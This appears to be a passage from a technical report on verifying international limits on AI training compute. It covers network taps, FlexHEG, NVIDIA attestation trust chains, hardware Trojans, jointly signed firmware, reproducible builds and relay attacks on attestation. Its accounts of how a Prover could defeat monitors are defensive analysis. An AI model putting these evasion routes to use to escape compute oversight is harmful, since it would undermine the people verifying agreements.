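A tap can also go inside the boundary, on the network that connects the accelerators. During training, chips exchange large blocks of numbers over this network at every step, so a tap there would record direct evidence of training. Cankaya treats such taps as an optional addition. The network's links carry far more data than those at the edge of the site, and a warden on them would slow the chips down. The blocks also mean little by themselves, so the Prover would have to supply a manifest linking them to particular jobs.

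One way to manage the volume is to record random samples of the light. The hardware engineering firm Amodo Design is testing whether splitters work reliably at the speeds of these links. If they do, the Verifier could add these taps quickly and at a reasonable cost.

The Verifier could instead draw smaller boundaries. Cankaya suggests that a boundary for inference could enclose a *pod* of only a few hundred accelerators. With pods of 400, the worked-example site would need 250 sets of taps. A single pod would need about 23 years to reach the cap of 10^26 FLOP, so a forbidden run would have to use many pods at once and exchange data across monitored links. Training methods that exchange little data would reduce this advantage. Lawful training runs use many pods too, so they would need larger boundaries.

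A Verifier could also test what is in a machine's memory by filling it with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces under a tight deadline. A machine reads its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds, but fetching the data from another server takes one to two microseconds. A late reply would suggest that the data is elsewhere and that something undeclared may be using the space. Filling the memory would also erase the intermediate state of any secret run. Cankaya estimates that refilling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and refilling its storage drives would take hours. As far as he knows, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

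### Digital perimeters and enclosed chips

The idea of recording traffic at a boundary predates the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues credit Harack and colleagues with introducing *digital perimeters*, which commit to the traffic of a whole cluster. The main difference is where the checking happens. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, the report by Harack and colleagues, confidential computations would run in the special data centre that both sides have verified. This is simpler to operate than a room of rival clusters, but both sides would have to agree that the shared data centre can be trusted.

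*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (FlexHEG) would put a security boundary around each accelerator. A *guarantee processor* would monitor how the accelerator is used, and a secure enclosure would protect the hardware against tampering. Its designers want to publish all the plans so that anyone can check them, and to let the parties update the rules after installation. Because the processor sits next to the accelerator, it could enforce a limit on training as well as help detect a breach. The enclosure would also protect the chip outside a guarded building.

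The drawback is that both sides would have to trust the guarantee processor, and gateway designers proposed their approach largely because they doubt that rival states can share a trusted chip. FlexHEG would also need a processor and an enclosure for each of the 100,000 accelerators at the worked-example site, whereas one gateway can serve many accelerators.

### How far testing has got

None of these designs has protected a real agreement, and most exist only on paper.

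| Option | What has to be built | What both sides rely on | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure gateway | Taps, wardens and hash processors on every link out of the site | Glass splitters, a guarded building | Design and a slow software simulation |
| Evaluation room | Three small clusters with one-way links | Diverse hardware, a guarded room | Working paper |
| Taps between accelerators | Optical taps for very fast links | Glass splitters, a guarded building | Feasibility tests |
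| Digital perimeters | Simple devices and a shared data centre | Jointly verified hardware and code | Proposal |
| FlexHEG | A processor and an enclosure for each accelerator | One open chip design | Proposal |

The gateway is close to existing technology in some respects. Researchers have built wardens that handle 100 gigabits per second, and network cards and taps of the required speed are on sale. The simulation by Cankaya and colleagues ran at only about 39 megabits per second. They expect the parts for a small demonstration, which could consist of one inference server, one gateway and one checking server, to cost less than the engineers' time. The gateway still needs a warden made for this purpose from an *FPGA*, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, and according to Cankaya, nobody has made one. An FPGA is attractive because a saboteur in the factory can't know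 which circuit it will later contain.

In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes a workshop of about 40 people, initiated by the Future of Life Institute. Participants largely agreed on a first version of a verification system, in which the Prover would declare its work and the Verifier would check it with off-chip devices and a cluster that can send out very little data. Those with technical backgrounds discussed whether the first demonstrations should use FPGAs or programmable network cards, which are easier to work with but less secure.

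In July 2026, AI developers asked the US government to support verification tools. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published afterwards, describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The pilot uses DiFR, a statistical test that allows for small differences between runs, so it doesn't yet rely on exact repetition.

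The other company, Lucid Computing, is fitting monitoring equipment to H100 servers in a research cluster so that an independent team can attack the equipment. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the cluster runs live work and belongs to a government-funded institute, which sets the test plan without Lucid reviewing it beforehand. The team will publish its results, including failures. These accounts come from the companies themselves, and a friendly research institute is a much easier host than a state that wants the equipment to fail.

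## Finding out whom a chip's attestation requires you to trust

The gateway's taps sit outside the accelerators so that the Verifier need not trust anything the accelerators report. Workload certificates, weight snapshots and licensed chips all depend on a signature from the Prover's own hardware, so a Verifier that uses them has to know whom that signature requires it to trust. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) says that today's trusted execution environments (TEEs) assume that the manufacturer is honest and that nobody with physical access will attack the chip. Both assumptions are doubtful between rival states, because the manufacturer may answer to one of the two governments and the Prover has the chips in its own building.

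### Tracing an attestation to its assumptions

A Verifier can start from the claim it wants to rely on and work down to whatever it cannot check:

1. Write down the exact claim, for example that a report comes from a genuine accelerator running the approved firmware.
2. For each signature, find out who made the key, who has held it and who certified it. Stop at a key that only its owner certifies.
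3. For each comparison, find out who supplied the correct value.
4. For each chip that performs a step, find out who designed, fabricated, packaged and installed it.
5. At every point, ask who could produce a "yes" when the true answer is "no", and what separate evidence would expose it.
6. Group the names by government, and count companies that one state can compel as a single party.

NVIDIA's H100 accelerator is a good test case because outsiders have studied its attestation in detail. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) pieced the process together from patents, source code and their own experiments.

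### The links behind one NVIDIA accelerator

Each H100 leaves the factory with a secret identity key burned into its circuits. According to NVIDIA's patents, only one security processor in the chip can read it. Someone who copied the key as it went into the chip could later sign as that chip from any machine. Depending on where the key originates, the copier could be an employee of NVIDIA, the foundry that fabricates the silicon (usually TSMC for leading AI chips) or the company that packages and tests the chip. The chip's owner might also extract the key later.

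A *certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, and a *certificate authority* is an organisation that issues certificates. The H100 has a chain of five certificates. The first covers the key that signs its reports, the second covers the identity key in the chip, and the other three belong to NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the accelerator model and NVIDIA's root authority. NVIDIA signs its own root certificate, so the chain ends there.

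The driver software on the host computer supplies the three upper certificates. Since a tampered driver could supply a false root, the checking program discards the driver's copy of the root and uses its own. This removes the need to trust the driver, but not the need to trust NVIDIA. Whoever controls NVIDIA's signing keys could certify a key that was never in an accelerator, and reports signed with that key would pass every cryptographic test. A registry of the public keys recorded at the factory could expose the false certificate, unless NVIDIA also supplied the registry.

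The checking program then uses an online NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, for instance because a key leaked. A dishonest service could keep approving a leaked key. It could also reject genuine keys, which would worry the Prover more. If the service stopped responding, the Verifier could not complete this check for any of the 100,000 accelerators at the worked-example site. Both sides could keep their own copies of the revocation list to guard against this.

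The checking program then reads the signed report, which has 64 records. Each contains a hash of one measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a security setting. The program compares these hashes with a list of correct values downloaded from another NVIDIA service. Even if all 64 match, the Verifier has learned only that the accelerator reported the values NVIDIA approves. NVIDIA wrote the firmware, listed the correct hashes, certified the key and answered the revocation query.

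The checking program runs on the host computer, so a compromised host could report that the check had passed regardless of what the accelerator sent. The Verifier therefore needs an attestation from the host processor too, which has its own key, certificates and vendor. That vendor is Intel or AMD, because NVIDIA's confidential computing works only with a protected virtual machine (a software-defined computer isolated from the rest of the host) on one of their processors. The Verifier could instead check the raw report on its own computer, but it would still depend on the host to confirm that the declared job used that accelerator. Some systems add a controller from another company, Microchip, that checks the accelerator's first firmware as it starts.

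| Link | Who could produce a false "yes" | What it could conceal | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity key | NVIDIA, foundry, packager | A report signed by another machine | One key in use at two places |
| Certificates | NVIDIA's certificate authorities | An accelerator that doesn't exist | Factory records from another source, physical inspection |
| Revocation service | NVIDIA | A key known to have leaked | The Verifier's own revocation list |
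| Measured values | NVIDIA, through its firmware or its reference list | Firmware that doesn't keep the agreed records | Independent review of the firmware |
| Host processor | Intel or AMD, their foundries, the owner of the host | A failed check | Repeating the check on the Verifier's computer |
| The silicon itself | Designer, foundry, packager | An accelerator that doesn't do what it reports | Scans of sampled chips, network taps |

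A government that can compel any of these companies has the same power as the company. NVIDIA, Intel, AMD and Microchip are all American, so for China most of the parties in the table amount to one, the United States. An American Verifier checking NVIDIA accelerators in China would worry mainly about the owner and much less about the vendor. The positions would reverse if the Chinese sites used accelerators from Huawei, which according to Baker and colleagues is among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing features. A kind of signature that is good evidence for one party to a treaty can therefore be nearly worthless to the other.

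Outsiders also can't examine much of the chain. When Gu and colleagues wrote their paper, NVIDIA had published the source code of only one component, the driver module in the host's operating system. The company's patents and one of its presentations differ over which processor inside the accelerator generates the report. The team also read all 4.2 million locations in the accelerator's control-register space with the protections switched on. Of these, 1,042 still returned values, and no public document explains what they all do. A Verifier would have to take NVIDIA's word that there is no backdoor, although these findings aren't evidence of one.

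NVIDIA's security model also leaves out an attacker who opens the package and probes the connection between the processor and its memory. The company considers such attacks highly impractical, and the H100 doesn't encrypt that memory during use. This choice is reasonable for a customer renting accelerators from a cloud company, but less so when the opponent is a state with its own laboratories and full possession of the hardware.

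### Why opening a finished chip does not settle the matter

Taking chips apart would not easily free a Verifier from trusting the suppliers. Shavit's inspectors would do this to look for damage left by the Prover, but a change built in at the factory is harder to find because it leaves no damage. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the main risk of *hardware Trojans*, malicious changes hidden in a circuit, in the early stages of design and manufacturing.

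Chip makers add small amounts of impurities, called dopants, to silicon to control how each transistor conducts. In 2018, Schneier's *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level* drew attention to research on hardware Trojans that alter only the dopants. These Trojans add no parts and leave the circuit's layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal them. They could, for example, weaken the circuit that generates secret keys. The researchers wrote that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice, so concern about them rests on laboratory demonstrations and on what a capable state could plausibly do.

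A second difficulty is that the examination destroys the chip. *Limitations of auditability in production processes*, from the Polish research centre CEZAMAT, points out that a successful test is evidence only about the chip tested, and that others from the same batch may differ. Chips can also be altered later, during assembly and packaging. Sampling answers part of this objection. If the Prover needed 10,000 altered accelerators for a secret run at the worked-example site, inspectors would have to open only 22 of the 100,000 for a 90% chance of picking at least one (the IAEA's approximate formula gives 24). At about $30,000 each, those 22 would cost $660,000. If inspectors recognised the alteration in only one in ten altered chips, they would need to open about 230, at a cost of $6.9 million, which is still about 0.2% of what the accelerators cost. If they could never recognise it, no sample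 would be large enough.

The Prover has to consider any device the Verifier helped to design or supply, because a single altered one could leak its secrets. Finding one altered device among 100,000 with 90% probability would mean opening 90,000 of them, so sampling can't reassure the Prover the way it can reassure a Verifier worried about widespread cheating.

Inspectors also need a reference to compare the chip with. Comparing it with the designer's files can reveal a change made by the foundry, but not a flaw the designer put there, because every chip will match the files. Inspectors may also be careless or dishonest. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a web forum post, proposes testing them by mixing deliberately altered chips into the samples. The manufacturer would have to make the altered chips, which gives it a new opportunity to cheat.

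*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys ways to check a chip's integrity from design through manufacturing and finds no single technique sufficient. Cankaya and colleagues, who cite the survey, list among its threats malicious circuit designs bought from other companies, dopant changes, and packagers swapping one piece of silicon for another. Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several techniques, with the strictest checks on the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. They also propose neutral bodies to do the checking and ways for manufacturers to share data without exposing secrets. A neutral body would help only if both rivals trusted it, so relying on one moves the root of trust to an institution.

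### Whether rivals can share a trusted chip

Researchers disagree about what to do next. Baker and colleagues think that two states could come to trust a chip's security features if the designer disclosed them, inspectors confirmed that real chips matched, and experts searched the design for flaws. To check the match, technicians would strip a sampled chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. The chip industry already does this to analyse failures and settle intellectual property disputes. Inspectors could focus on a small security module instead of the whole accelerator. Baker and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such focused scans may catch even some hardware Trojans that aren't made of ordinary digital circuits.

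Open designs for roots of trust exist, but a chip could include an open module as a decoy while other circuits are actually in control. Another way to check a design is to rerun the software that converts it into a layout, but that software doesn't always give the same result twice, and running it on a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Designers would also have to reveal valuable secrets, although Baker and colleagues note that much of the leading designs has reportedly been stolen already.

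Several other groups favour open hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect their guarantee processor, the open security chip at the centre of FlexHEG, to be most distinctive in international agreements. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from the blockchain research company Flashbots, argues that a verifiable supply chain is within reach, and that some existing protections, such as locking a circuit so that the foundry can't copy it, serve the designer but do little for the user. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American think tank IFP, calls for a publicly funded open research programme. Little has been spent so far. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and they found that most of the specific problems they list had received little or no work by early 2025. Security researchers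 can usually trust somebody in the supply chain, but here the designer, manufacturer, cloud company and user may all be working for the same government.

Cankaya expects this effort to fail, at least for processors as complex as those in a data centre. His main evidence is that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for inspecting weapons and, in his account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One review of that work concluded that there was still no accepted way to prove an electronic system free of vulnerabilities. His system therefore limits joint inspection to optical parts, which have no logic that anyone could secretly exploit, and duplicates everything else.

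The nuclear record is strong evidence against sharing a whole accelerator but weaker evidence against sharing a small module, since the one success was with very simple chips. It is not yet clear whether secure boot, key storage and signing can fit into something simple enough. FlexHEG needs a more capable chip, because its guarantee processor has to interpret what the accelerator is doing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that FlexHEG's designers accept that early versions may have to trade security against the sophistication of the rules they can enforce. FlexHEG also needs cooperation from the very few companies that design and make leading chips.

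Ansari takes a position in between. He would require only that tampering with the hardware leave evidence, as the IAEA does with its seals, and not that the hardware be tamper-proof. That standard works well against a covert adversary and makes the sampling figures above more encouraging. It works less well against a flaw the designer put into every chip, because there is no later tampering to find.

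### What duplicated checks still assume

Cankaya's approach removes the shared processor but keeps two large assumptions. One is secure physical custody, which the gateway design leaves for others to solve. An optical splitter may be easy to inspect, but somebody has to make sure that nobody replaces it after the inspection.

The other is that each side can trust its own equipment. This is harder than it sounds, because few states make advanced chips entirely at home. If both sides' processors came from the same foundry, one Trojan might affect both and their results would still agree. Baker and colleagues suggest that a Verifier buy from suppliers it trusts and run the same computation on devices from different ones, so that a backdoor in a single product would cause a mismatch. Concentration in the industry limits how different those suppliers can be. Even an optical tap needs a sophisticated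 signal processor in its receiver to turn light into bits. Cankaya acknowledges that securing the supply of such processors takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one country's security agencies have to trust them. That is hard to reconcile with his target of deploying within weeks or months, unless the agencies already have suitable parts or accept weaker ones at first.

When they repeat the Prover's work, the two sides also cannot easily avoid using the same type of accelerator. They could imitate the accelerator exactly in software on processors they trust, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed put the overhead at around 10,000 times. Withholding the expected answer from an untrusted accelerator, as in Cankaya's evaluation room, adds much less overhead.

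The argument for duplicated checks and restricted outputs is stronger when the goal is to protect the Prover's secrets, because scanning samples can't rule out a single spying device. Baker and colleagues also recommend physically limiting what monitoring devices can send, so the disagreement on this point is smaller than it first appears. Outside devices can only infer what happened inside an accelerator. A vetted security module would add evidence that they can't supply, but it would have to be built into new chips, so it wouldn't help with the millions already in use.

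| Design | What the Verifier finally trusts | What the Prover finally trusts | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA attestation as sold | NVIDIA, the foundry, the packager, the host-processor maker, and the owner not to open the chip | The same suppliers, with its secrets | Any of these suppliers, a government that compels one, or an owner with a good laboratory |
| Shavit's logging chips | The suppliers, and that tampering leaves visible damage | Limits on what inspectors can see and take | A supplier, or an owner whose tampering leaves no trace |
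| Open security module with sampled scans (Baker and colleagues) | That experts found the design's flaws and that scans reveal changes | The same, for every device | A designer or foundry whose change escapes review |
| FlexHEG (Aarne and Petrie) | An open guarantee processor and a sealed enclosure | The same, and the process for changing the rules | A supplier, or someone who opens the enclosure unnoticed |
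| Gateway and evaluation room (Cankaya and colleagues; Cankaya) | Glass splitters, physical custody, its own processors | Glass splitters, physical custody, its own processors | Corrupt guards, or a supplier common to both sides |
| Shared data centre (Harack and colleagues) | Joint inspection of the centre's hardware and code | The same | Whoever alters the centre without the inspectors noticing |
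| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics, its own checking software, and other evidence that the declarations are complete | The mathematics and its own proving software | A Prover that leaves work out of its declarations |

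## Controlling who signs firmware and confirming what it contains

Firmware starts a device and controls its hardware, and the maker can usually replace it long after the device has left the factory. A chip with secure boot accepts a new version only if it is signed with the right key, so whoever holds that key can change what the device does without physical access to it. Suppose inspectors open a sample of accelerators at the worked-example site in March and find every circuit as designed. In April, the keyholder signs an update that makes the chips omit some jobs from their records. The accelerators would still pass the same inspection, because their circuits have not changed.

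Attestation might not reveal the update, because firmware helps produce the attestation. If the new version replaces the code that measures everything loaded after it, the chip can keep reporting the old hashes. A signer may also be able to target a single machine. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes an open-source security chip for which signers can limit a signature to particular devices, so finding sound firmware on one chip would be weak evidence about the firmware on others.

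Firmware can also restrict the work that chips do. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of firmware that blocks training across more than 16 chips. A Verifier might welcome such a rule, but a Prover would want to know who could change it.

### Who holds the signing key

The vendor usually signs firmware alone. NVIDIA signs the firmware for its accelerators' management processor with its private key, according to Gu and colleagues. The vendor knows the code best and can release a fix as soon as it is ready. But if the vendor and the Prover answer to the same government, the Prover can have any version it likes signed and installed. If the vendor answers to the Verifier's government, the Prover has to worry about what each update contains. Baker and colleagues think the parties would need a secure way to revoke the key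 of a designer they don't trust.

If only the Verifier held the signing key, the Prover could not load firmware that keeps fewer records. But the Verifier could then sign firmware that copies the Prover's secrets or stops its chips, and few states would accept that risk in their accelerators. The arrangement is more reasonable for a device whose every output the Prover can check, such as the hash processor in the secure gateway.

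Accelerators could be designed to run only firmware that both sides have signed. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a specification for an open security block in data-centre chips, already allows for two signatures of equal weight, one from the manufacturer and one from the device's owner. A treaty could assign these signatures to the Prover and the Verifier instead. The Prover could then block firmware that spied on it, and the Verifier could block firmware that kept no records.

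An agreement with more members could accept any *k* signatures out of *n*. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short program in which the device counts valid signatures from different authorised parties and accepts the update once it has enough. Cryptographers also use *threshold signatures*, in which the parties jointly produce a single signature from shares of one key. Counting separate signatures is simpler and shows who approved a version.

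| Who must sign | What a dishonest signer could do | What an urgent patch needs |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor alone | Change any device that installs its updates | One signature |
| Verifier alone | Spy through the devices or disable them | One signature, from a rival |
| Prover and Verifier | Block any update | Review and agreement by both |
| Any two of three parties | Nothing alone, but two could combine against the third | Two signatures |

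### Vetoes and urgent patches

If old firmware can keep running, a veto over updates does little harm, but the Prover could also keep using a version with a known flaw. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the FlexHEG series, proposes giving each version a limited lifetime, perhaps a month for the earliest releases. A device whose firmware expires locks itself until its owner installs a new version. A Verifier with a veto over updates could then shut down all 100,000 accelerators at the worked-example site by refusing to sign anything for a month.

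Aarne and Petrie propose letting fewer parties, perhaps only one, extend the lifetime of the current firmware version, so that a dispute over new rules leaves the old ones in force. But a state could agree to a stricter version and then secretly sign an extension of the looser one for some of its own data centres. Requiring more signatures for an extension would let parties veto it again. Chips could report which version they run and block any return to an older one, but the state could claim that some chips had gone missing in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each signing key inside a device that numbers its signatures, so that nobody could sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

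Urgent patches make short licence lifetimes more important. If a researcher finds a flaw that lets an operator switch off the recording of jobs, the flaw stays open while the two sides review the patch. But a party that signs without reading the patch gives up the benefit of the second signature. Petrie and Aarne point out that devices with three-month licences could run without a patch for three months. In that time, the worked-example site could do 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, almost three times the cap. Until both sides have signed, the Verifier could rely more on network taps, which don't depend on the accelerators' firmware.

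Petrie and Aarne would also require fewer signatures for smaller changes, such as adjusting a setting within an agreed range. Another safeguard is a basic version of the firmware that devices fall back on when their regular firmware expires. It would allow small computations but not frontier training. Petrie and Aarne expect this version to be very hard to build at first. If nobody could revoke it, repairing a flaw in it would require the users' cooperation.

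### Losing a key

In 2023, criminals stole files from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and published private keys that the company used to sign firmware for dozens of its products. In some machines, the hardware permanently stored the fingerprint of the accepted key, so MSI couldn't replace that key with an update.

Security chips often fix the key in this way on purpose. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's start-up code checks the vendor's public key against a hash stored in fuses, which the factory can set only once, and the chip fails to start if they don't match. This stops an attacker from substituting a new key but makes a stolen key hard to replace. OpenTitan chips have spare slots for the maker's keys, and the factory can mark a stolen key as invalid in new chips, but chips made before the theft was discovered remain exposed.

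Recovery at the worked-example site could therefore mean replacing devices, or guarding and inspecting them more closely until replacements arrive. Requiring both sides to sign updates reduces the damage, because a thief with one key can't produce an update that the devices accept.

### Compiling the firmware twice

A second signature is worth little if the signer doesn't know what the file contains. Programmers write *source code*, which other people can read, and a *compiler* turns it into the binary file that the device runs, which is very hard to read. A *reproducible build* connects the two by making the compiler produce exactly the same file every time. For treaty equipment, it would work as follows:

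1. The developer publishes the complete source code, including every library it uses.
2. Both sides agree on the exact compiler, settings, folder names and recorded date.
3. Each side compiles the code on its own computers.
4. The two sides compare the hashes of their files. A difference of one bit would change the hash.
5. If the hashes match, each side signs that file.
6. When a device is running, the Verifier compares the hash it reports with the agreed one.

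Open-source programmers have worked on the third and fourth steps for years. Members of the community behind Debian, a free operating system, launched the Reproducible Builds project in 2015, according to *Lila* (2026). Ordinary compilation often puts the time or a folder path into the file, or combines its parts in a different order each time. According to *Kettle* (2026), a single component that varies breaks the guarantee for everything built from it.

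Matching builds also help only if someone checks them. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) lists the web browser Chromium among the programs outsiders can already reproduce, but reports that very few independent parties rebuild software and compare the results. F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, has a separate server that tests every app after publication, according to *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026). A treaty would provide two such checkers, each with a strong motive to find a difference.

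Attestation means little without a trustworthy hash to compare it with, and software for trusted execution environments has a poor record of providing one. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 such deployments and found that 88 lacked published source code, a published reference to compare with, or both. The team reproduced seven of the other 27 from public instructions and three more with the developers' help, which left 91% of the total unreproducible.

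Where the team found the cause of a mismatch, it was usually mundane. Microsoft's CCF, a framework for confidential applications, matched only after its developers disclosed the folder they had compiled it in. Two other packages created a new security certificate during each build, which changed the hash. Treaty firmware could avoid that problem by leaving certificates and keys out of the measured file and loading them after attestation. Ten of the 12 developers whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed said they didn't prioritise or consider reproducibility. That suggests the main obstacle is a lack of motivation, and a treaty could provide that motivation.

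Publishing the source is harder for accelerators, whose makers keep most of their firmware secret. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover and Verifier could jointly create the reference hash by simulating a compliant start-up inside a confidential computing system. Wilde and colleagues describe a similar proposal to compile the code inside a trusted execution environment, which then signs the hash of the result. Both methods would keep the firmware secret, but they would make the reference hash depend on the security of another chip.

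### What matching hashes leave open

If the hashes match, both sides know that the agreed source code and tools produce the file they signed. The source code could still be harmful, because a flaw that both sets of reviewers missed would appear in both builds. Shorter programs are easier to review. Baker and colleagues point out that the Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, while some open-source hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, have only tens of thousands.

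The compiler could also insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code. If both sides used the same altered compiler, they would get the same altered file and matching hashes. To guard against this, the two sides could first build the agreed compiler from its source code, each using a different existing compiler. The two resulting copies should produce identical firmware. A mismatch would suggest that someone had altered one of the existing compilers, but this check would miss the same change made to both.

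The hash that a device reports is only as reliable as the code that calculates it. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious firmware might hide its own changes, because firmware attests to itself. The chain of checks starts with code in read-only memory, which OpenTitan keeps as simple as possible because nobody can rewrite it after manufacture. To confirm what this code contains, technicians would have to open sampled chips and read the memory under a microscope, and they would also need to look for ways to bypass the code. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes a backup mechanism for repairing critical flaws in this code on chips already in use, so the Verifier would have to know who controls any such mechanism.

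A reproducible build can't show that the chip executes the firmware correctly. Caliptra's circuit design and firmware are public, but its specification doesn't cover how a foundry builds Caliptra into a finished chip or what an attacker could do by opening the package.

### Choosing which devices to install and which to dismantle

Random selection lets each side check hardware that the other has made. One side manufactures more devices than the site needs, and the other chooses at random which of the finished devices to install and which to take apart. The manufacturer can't send sound devices to the laboratory and altered ones to the data centre, because it doesn't know the choice in advance.

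If the manufacturer had altered 5% of a large batch, dismantling 60 randomly chosen devices would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of revealing at least one altered device. If the technicians recognised only half of the alterations, they would need to dismantle about 120 for the same chance.

Suppose each of the 250 pods at the worked-example site needed one monitoring device. The manufacturer would supply 310, and the other side would pick 60 at random to dismantle and install the remaining 250. If 16 of the 310 (about 5%) were altered, the chance of finding at least one would be about 97%, because nearly a fifth of the batch is dismantled. If only one was altered, the chance would be 19%, so random selection, like sampled scans, is weak against a single spying device.

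Aarne and Petrie apply the same idea to mass production. They would send chips from each production line to randomly assigned testing facilities and give each customer a random selection of finished devices, so that nobody could arrange to buy an altered batch. They would also thoroughly test one device in 1,000. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 altered devices. With 10,000 altered devices, about the number that could reach the cap in 330 days, the chance would be above 99.9%.

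The chosen devices also need seals and an escort until installation. Otherwise, a manufacturer that learned which ones were going to the site could alter them on the way. The laboratory's findings don't cover firmware that the installed devices load later, so those devices should start with the file that both sides compiled.

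## Tying an attestation to a particular machine

Agreed firmware helps only if the Verifier can tell which machines are running it. The vendor's certificates show that a genuine chip signed the attestation report, and the report lists the software on that chip, but neither shows where the chip is. Suppose an inspector at the worked-example site picks an accelerator, requests a report and receives a valid one listing the agreed firmware. That report might describe a different accelerator, in the next hall or in another city, while the one in front of the inspector runs software that keeps no records.

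Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, named this substitution the *cuckoo attack*, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own. Other researchers call it a relay attack.

### Why a machine can't vouch for itself

Parno studied personal computers with a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a small security chip that records which software the computer loaded and signs the record. Someone about to use an unfamiliar computer can request the signed record from its TPM. But the request and the reply pass through the computer's own software, which may be what the user wants to check. That software could return a flawless record from a TPM in a different machine that the attacker owns. The manufacturer's certificate doesn't reveal the substitution, because it shows only that the signing key belongs to some genuine TPM.

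Parno wrote out the user's reasoning as six rules of formal logic and found that together they imply the same computer is both trusted and untrusted. He traced this contradiction to the rule that accepts a computer's own claim about which TPM it contains. To fix it, the user needs either a direct hardware connection to the TPM or a trusted person who can say which TPM is inside.

*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) distinguishes between checking that a genuine security module exists and checking that it resides in a particular device. Ordinary attestation shows only that a genuine module exists.

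Some simpler remedies don't work. De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020), in *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*, point out that plugging a cable into the machine is not enough, because the machine's software also handles messages sent over the cable. For phones and laptops, they propose that the user touch the built-in fingerprint reader during the check, since a distant machine can't easily reproduce a live finger. Accelerators have no fingerprint reader. Disconnecting the network stops a live relay, but Parno notes that an attacker who owns the other machine could have extracted its key beforehand and copied it to the local one.

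Parno's trusted person is easier to arrange under a treaty. *SGXIO* (2017), a design for protecting input and output on Intel processors, has the system's builders record the key of a machine's TPM in advance, so that a report signed with any other key fails. The chip registry could do the same for accelerators if it lists each one's public key. An unlisted accelerator could then no longer stand in for a listed one. If the Verifier received fresh reports under all 100,000 registered keys, it would know that 100,000 registered accelerators were in a good state, unless one of the following had happened:

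- Somebody had moved accelerators, with their keys, to another site.
- Somebody had copied keys out of the accelerators.
- The registry had listed the wrong keys from the start.

Parno warned that a certificate from a third party only moves the problem, because the third party also has to find out which key is in which machine.

### When keys leave their chips

In 2025, researchers with physical access to current Intel and AMD server processors extracted the keys that sign the processors' attestations and showed that this also broke the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to resist attacks requiring physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change this position.

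This scope, like NVIDIA's similar exclusion, suits cloud customers better than it suits a treaty. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) argues that a cloud company that attacked its own machines would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. A treaty can't rely on this argument, because the party being checked has physical access to the machines and may value a secret training run more than its reputation.

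For now, a valid signature shows that someone has the key, but not necessarily that the registered accelerator took part. New hardware may eventually close this gap, but Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers waiting for it unrealistic.

### Binding evidence that relies on the operator

Rezabek and colleagues designed *Data Center Execution Assurance* to close the gap for cloud customers. It combines the processor's usual attestation with a report from a TPM, whose certificate the cloud company issues for its own machines. Both reports cover parts of the same start-up, such as the firmware and the operating system, so a program in the protected area can compare them. If the reports come from machines that started differently, they won't match.

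At a site where thousands of servers load identical software, matching start-up records would be weak evidence that two reports came from the same machine. The version for customers who rent a whole server is stricter. The TPM's signing key works only if the server started with the expected software, and the processor's report includes a hash of that key's public half, which ties the two reports together. The team built the design on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and formally proved that it resists relayed reports.

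The proof assumes that the cloud company issues honest TPM certificates and that nobody tampers with the hardware. In the simpler version, the company also runs the TPM in software, so the result depends almost entirely on its good conduct. At the worked-example site, the operator is the Prover, so the design would amount to one more declaration by the Prover.

Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* does not use a TPM. Each processor has a unique identifier that its maker's certificates or its signed reports confirm. An organisation signs a certificate for the identifier of every machine it manages, and the Verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation. The comparison takes about 5 milliseconds, while Sakurai cites 300 to 550 milliseconds for obtaining a TPM report in the design by Rezabek and colleagues.

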